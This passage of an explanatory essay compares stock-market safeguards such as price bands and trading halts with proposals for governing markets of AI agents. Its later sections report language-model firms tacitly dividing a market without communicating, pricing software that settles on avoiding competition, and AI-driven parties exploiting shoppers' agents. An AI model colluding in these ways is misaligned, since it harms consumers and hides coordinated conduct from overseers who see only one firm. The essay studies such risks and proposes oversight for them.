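Knight was already subject to the rule but had not connected its limits to its orders. It paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The problem continues at other firms. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a 2026 summary by the organisation that supervises American brokers, criticises firms for relying on several separate controls without considering them together.

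Exchanges address harm that arises between firms by acting on the market as a whole. In June 2010, they began to pause trading in single shares after sharp moves. The SEC approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, in May 2012, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains that the new rule forbids trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If trading inside the band is impossible for more than 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole stock market after a very large fall.

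| Safeguard | 6 May 2010 | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size check on each order | Would probably have passed the mutual fund's sales | Would have passed most orders |
| Check for duplicate orders | No duplicates to catch in the fund's selling | Could have caught the repeated orders |
| Total capital limit with an automatic stop | Unlikely to stop a fund selling within its means | Would have stopped the orders early |
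| Price bands on each share | Would have blocked the trades at extreme prices | Would have slowed trading in some shares |
| Short halt | Came just before the E-mini recovered | Would have delayed the faulty server but not fixed it |

The five-second pause is encouraging evidence for halts, but it is one case, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without it. The CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change and cancel orders. Kirilenko and colleagues also prefer short pauses followed by an organised reopening to a tax or fee on fast traders, which they say would probably raise costs for everyone else.

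A halt in one market can leave problems in others. On 6 May, shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover, and the CME Group responded by asking for uniform limits across markets. Halts can also stop trading unnecessarily. The law firm Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* reports that a single mistaken trade could set off the original pauses. Price bands reduce this problem by blocking the mistaken trade.

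Price bands miss slow falls because the band follows the price down. A share that lost 1% every minute would stay about 2.5% below its five-minute average, well inside a 5% band, but would be down 26% after half an hour.

Another objection is that halts can cause the falls they are meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt soon may sell now to avoid being stuck, which pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, both times within minutes of reopening after the first halt, and regulators then suspended the scheme. A rush to sell before the market closed could explain this, but so could ordinary panic. The length of a halt probably matters, because traders have more reason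 to sell early if they might be stuck until the next day than if they might be stuck for five minutes.

### Markets made of AI agents

AI researchers have begun to treat these cases as previews of how AI agents could fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents, and uses the German petrol market as a case of collusion. Two departments' agents that keep re-sorting the same folder would be miscoordinating. The survey also covers conditions that make such failures more likely, including selection pressures. A petrol company that tries several pricing programs and keeps the most profitable may end up with the one that avoids competition, even if it never checks how the program works.

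In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that the problem could become much larger. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work, might first emerge from many less capable agents with complementary skills. AI safety research has mostly assumed that it will arrive as a single system. Testing each agent separately would miss what such a group can do. They propose that agents trade in controlled markets, with records that auditors can check, reputations that follow each agent, and human oversight of the whole.

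*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such a market a "sandbox economy". Unlike a coding agent's sandbox, it can't be completely closed, because a market that never affects the human economy would have no value. Designers therefore have to decide how easily events inside can spread outside. They also have to set safeguards in advance, since agents can make thousands of decisions before a person could review one. Price bands already work this way, which makes the idea more credible, but they protect a market whose products and prices are well defined. Setting similar limits for agents that trade advice or software would be much harder.

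*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment that tests published rules governing all the firms in a market at once. It uses the same kind of market as a 2024 study in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to sell. Without communicating, the firms in the 2024 study came to specialise in different goods, so that each faced less competition. An approver at one of these firms would have no reason to object to a decision to sell more of one good and less of another, because such decisions are normal. Only someone who can see what every firm sells could see that the firms had divided the market.

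These proposals need someone with the authority to set the rules, but often nobody owns the shared environment. Even in the stock market, the exchange that paused the E-mini could not pause trading in shares elsewhere. The price bands work because the exchanges and FINRA adopted a joint plan, under which a single processor serves all of them (SEC, 2024). That required a regulator, and the SEC says its staff worked with the exchanges on the response to the crash.

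No one has a comparable role over petrol prices. Each company controls its own software, and the authority that collects prices doesn't set them. Competition law mainly targets communication between rivals, and Clark and Ershov note that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries. They suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This would be a useful check for the simpler programs, but it may be less reliable for language models, since a few harmless words in the instructions changed prices substantially, and a company can rewrite its instructions after the test.

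An online marketplace does have an owner, who could change how it displays or ranks sellers to reward lower prices. But owners have their own interests. *Institutional AI* cites 2026 research by Affonso in which a marketplace and its sellers each learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents, without any agreement between them. The marketplace was the only party able to oversee the whole market, and it was profiting from the harm.
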